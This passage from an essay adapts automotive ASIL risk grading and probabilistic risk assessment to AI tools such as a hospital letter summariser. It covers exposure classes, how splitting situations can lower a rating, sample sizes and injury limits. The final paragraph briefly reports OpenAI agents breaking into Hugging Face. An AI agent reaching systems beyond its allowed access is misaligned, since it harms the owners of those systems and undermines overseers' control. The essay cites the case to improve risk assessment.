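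The complaint about arithmetic applies less to the car grades, because adding exposure and controllability classes approximates multiplying two probabilities. The grades put the clinics in the wrong order because each class is so wide, but the evidence may not support narrower classes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) favours a quantitative method, but it also asks assessors for orders of magnitude, because there is too little data on rare or novel AI failures to give exact probabilities.

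Krisper proposes instead estimating real quantities as ranges and simulating the results. That would distinguish the two clinics, but it wouldn't necessarily make analysts agree more. Khastgir and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Goerlandt and others, which found that different teams got significantly different results from quantitative risk analyses too.

His objection to the borders between classes is harder to answer. He estimates that lowering a grade from D to C halves the development effort, so a small disagreement about one rating can involve a lot of money. Analysts can easily disagree about exposure, because the standard lets them rate a situation either by its share of operating time or by how often it occurs. Suppose a hospital summarises its pain clinic's letters on one morning a month, and they make up 0.5% of all the hospital's letters. The situation rates E2 by share but E3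 by frequency. For a patient who reads only the summary, E2 gives a grade of B and E3 gives a C.

### Fifteen rare situations instead of one common one

An analyst can also lower the exposure rating by splitting a situation, as with the unlit roads and the list of risky drugs. Suppose 12% of a hospital's letters list a risky drug and patients read only the summaries, so the failure is graded D. If the analyst divides those letters into 15 groups by drug and ward, each with 0.8% of all letters, every group is rated E2 and graded B. Merging the safety goals afterwards doesn't restore the D, because the merged goal takes the highest grade among them, which is still B.

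The car standard warns against detail that improperly lowers the ASIL, but leaves analysts to decide what is improper. A simple check would be to add up the shares of all situations with the same hazard, severity and controllability, and to use the higher exposure class if the total falls in one. Here, 15 × 0.8% is 12%, which restores exposure class E4 and ASIL D.

Some splits are legitimate. Chomicz and colleagues give a sample rationale that rates "stopped at intersection" as E4, but lowers it to E3 when someone is also crossing on foot or by bicycle. This split is fair because a car that lurches forward can hit that person only if they are there. Separating children from adults, however, would only make each group rarer. The proposed vocabulary prevents this by treating "child" and "non-motorist" as the same term, since age isn't supposed to affect the rating.

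*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explicitly allows analysts to add factors to a scenario when the first estimate is too cautious, even though this may lower the exposure. For the summariser, an analyst might argue that ten times the usual dose of a certain drug is dangerous only to patients with weak kidneys. If that is true, counting only their letters is reasonable, but the analyst has to show that the other patients would be unharmed, or rate them separately.

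The exposure rating can be too low even when nobody is trying to lower it. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) covers an emergency manoeuvre that a car performs only in rare and dangerous situations. Because those situations are rare, some of the worst received only ASIL A or QM, and the researchers decided they could not use the grades to determine their safety goal.

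An AI that advises doctors on poisonings would raise the same difficulty. Poisonings might make up 0.5% of a hospital's cases, which is E2, but all of the AI's cases, which is E4. Raters should therefore state which total they used to calculate an AI system's exposure, and the safer choice is the total of the system's own uses.

### The records a deployer would need

Carmakers can look up many exposure ratings in the German industry association's catalogue, which draws on traffic statistics. Even so, Schranner and colleagues warn that ratings differ between analysts, and that the same analyst's ratings differ from one occasion to the next. A hospital that buys a summariser has no such catalogue and has to build the evidence from its own records.

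For exposure, the hospital needs to know how many letters the summariser handles and what share of them list each risky drug, broken down by clinic so that an average doesn't hide a higher share in the cancer ward. It also needs enough letters to tell the exposure classes apart. If 12 of the first 100 letters list a risky drug, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, which covers both E3 and E4. To be 95% confident that a share of about 12% is above 10%, the hospital needs roughly 700 letters. To show that a share of about 0.8% is below 1%, it needs more than 5,000. A small practice may never collect that many, and should then use the higher class.

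To rate controllability, the hospital could log whether the pharmacist opened the original letter, how long the check took and what they corrected. But the corrections would include only errors that someone noticed, so they can't replace a test with planted errors. To rate severity, the hospital needs a pharmacist or doctor to judge how much harm a tenfold error would do for each drug.

The groups in the pod workshop disagreed mostly about details they hadn't been given, which suggests that raters should record their assumptions as well. Two people at the hospital could rate the summariser separately, write down their assumptions, and then compare. If one assumed that the pharmacist works weekends and the other didn't, they can check the rota. If they still disagree, they would choose the higher class under the standard's rule on reasonable doubt. Khastgir and colleagues thought a second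 team too slow and expensive for carmakers, but a hospital with three or four AI tools could probably manage one.

### Estimating the harm directly

With good records, a deployer could skip the classes and estimate how often people will get hurt. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose something close to this for self-driving cars. They argue that nobody can list all the situations such a car might meet, and that the car's own behaviour partly determines its exposure. A car designed to brake gently will keep its distance and rarely need to brake hard. Analysts can take exposure for human-driven cars from traffic statistics, but a self-driving car's exposure depends on the system they are analysing.

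They would instead set a limit on how often each level of harm may occur, and then sort every possible incident into types that don't overlap. A collision with a pedestrian at below 10 kilometres an hour might be one type, and a faster one another. For each level of harm, the rule is

expected harm from type 1 + type 2 + … + type n < the limit for that level.

Suppose a hospital sets a limit of three serious injuries per million letters. With risky drugs in 12% of letters, 120,000 of those million will list one. If the summariser gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, 12 of those letters will have a wrong dose, and if the pharmacist misses 20% of them, 2.4 patients will be hurt. That is within the limit, but it leaves only 0.6 injuries for all other kinds of incident combined, such as a summary that omits a drug.

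Splitting gains an analyst nothing here, because each of the 15 groups would account for 0.16 injuries and the total would still be 2.4. The estimate also reflects improvements that don't change the grades. If the pharmacist caught 89% of errors instead of 80%, the controllability rating would still be C3, but the estimate would fall from 2.4 to 1.3.

The drawback is that the hospital has to know the error rate, which the car grades leave out. To show with 95% confidence that a summariser gets no more than one dose in 10,000 wrong, testers would have to check about 30,000 letters and find no errors. They would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model. Someone also has to decide how many injuries are acceptable. Warg and colleagues don't give a figure, but expect society and customers to set an upper limit.

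Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose models. Engineers used the method in the Apollo programme and now use it for nuclear power stations. Assessors start from what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

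They acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate the risk from a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. But a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may fail in ways the analysis didn't anticipate.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found such a way. Beforehand, an assessor would probably have assigned a break-in to a very low band, for the same reason a car analyst would have chosen E0. But the method would have required the assessor to write down that the agents had no route to the internet, and a colleague could then have asked how anyone knew.
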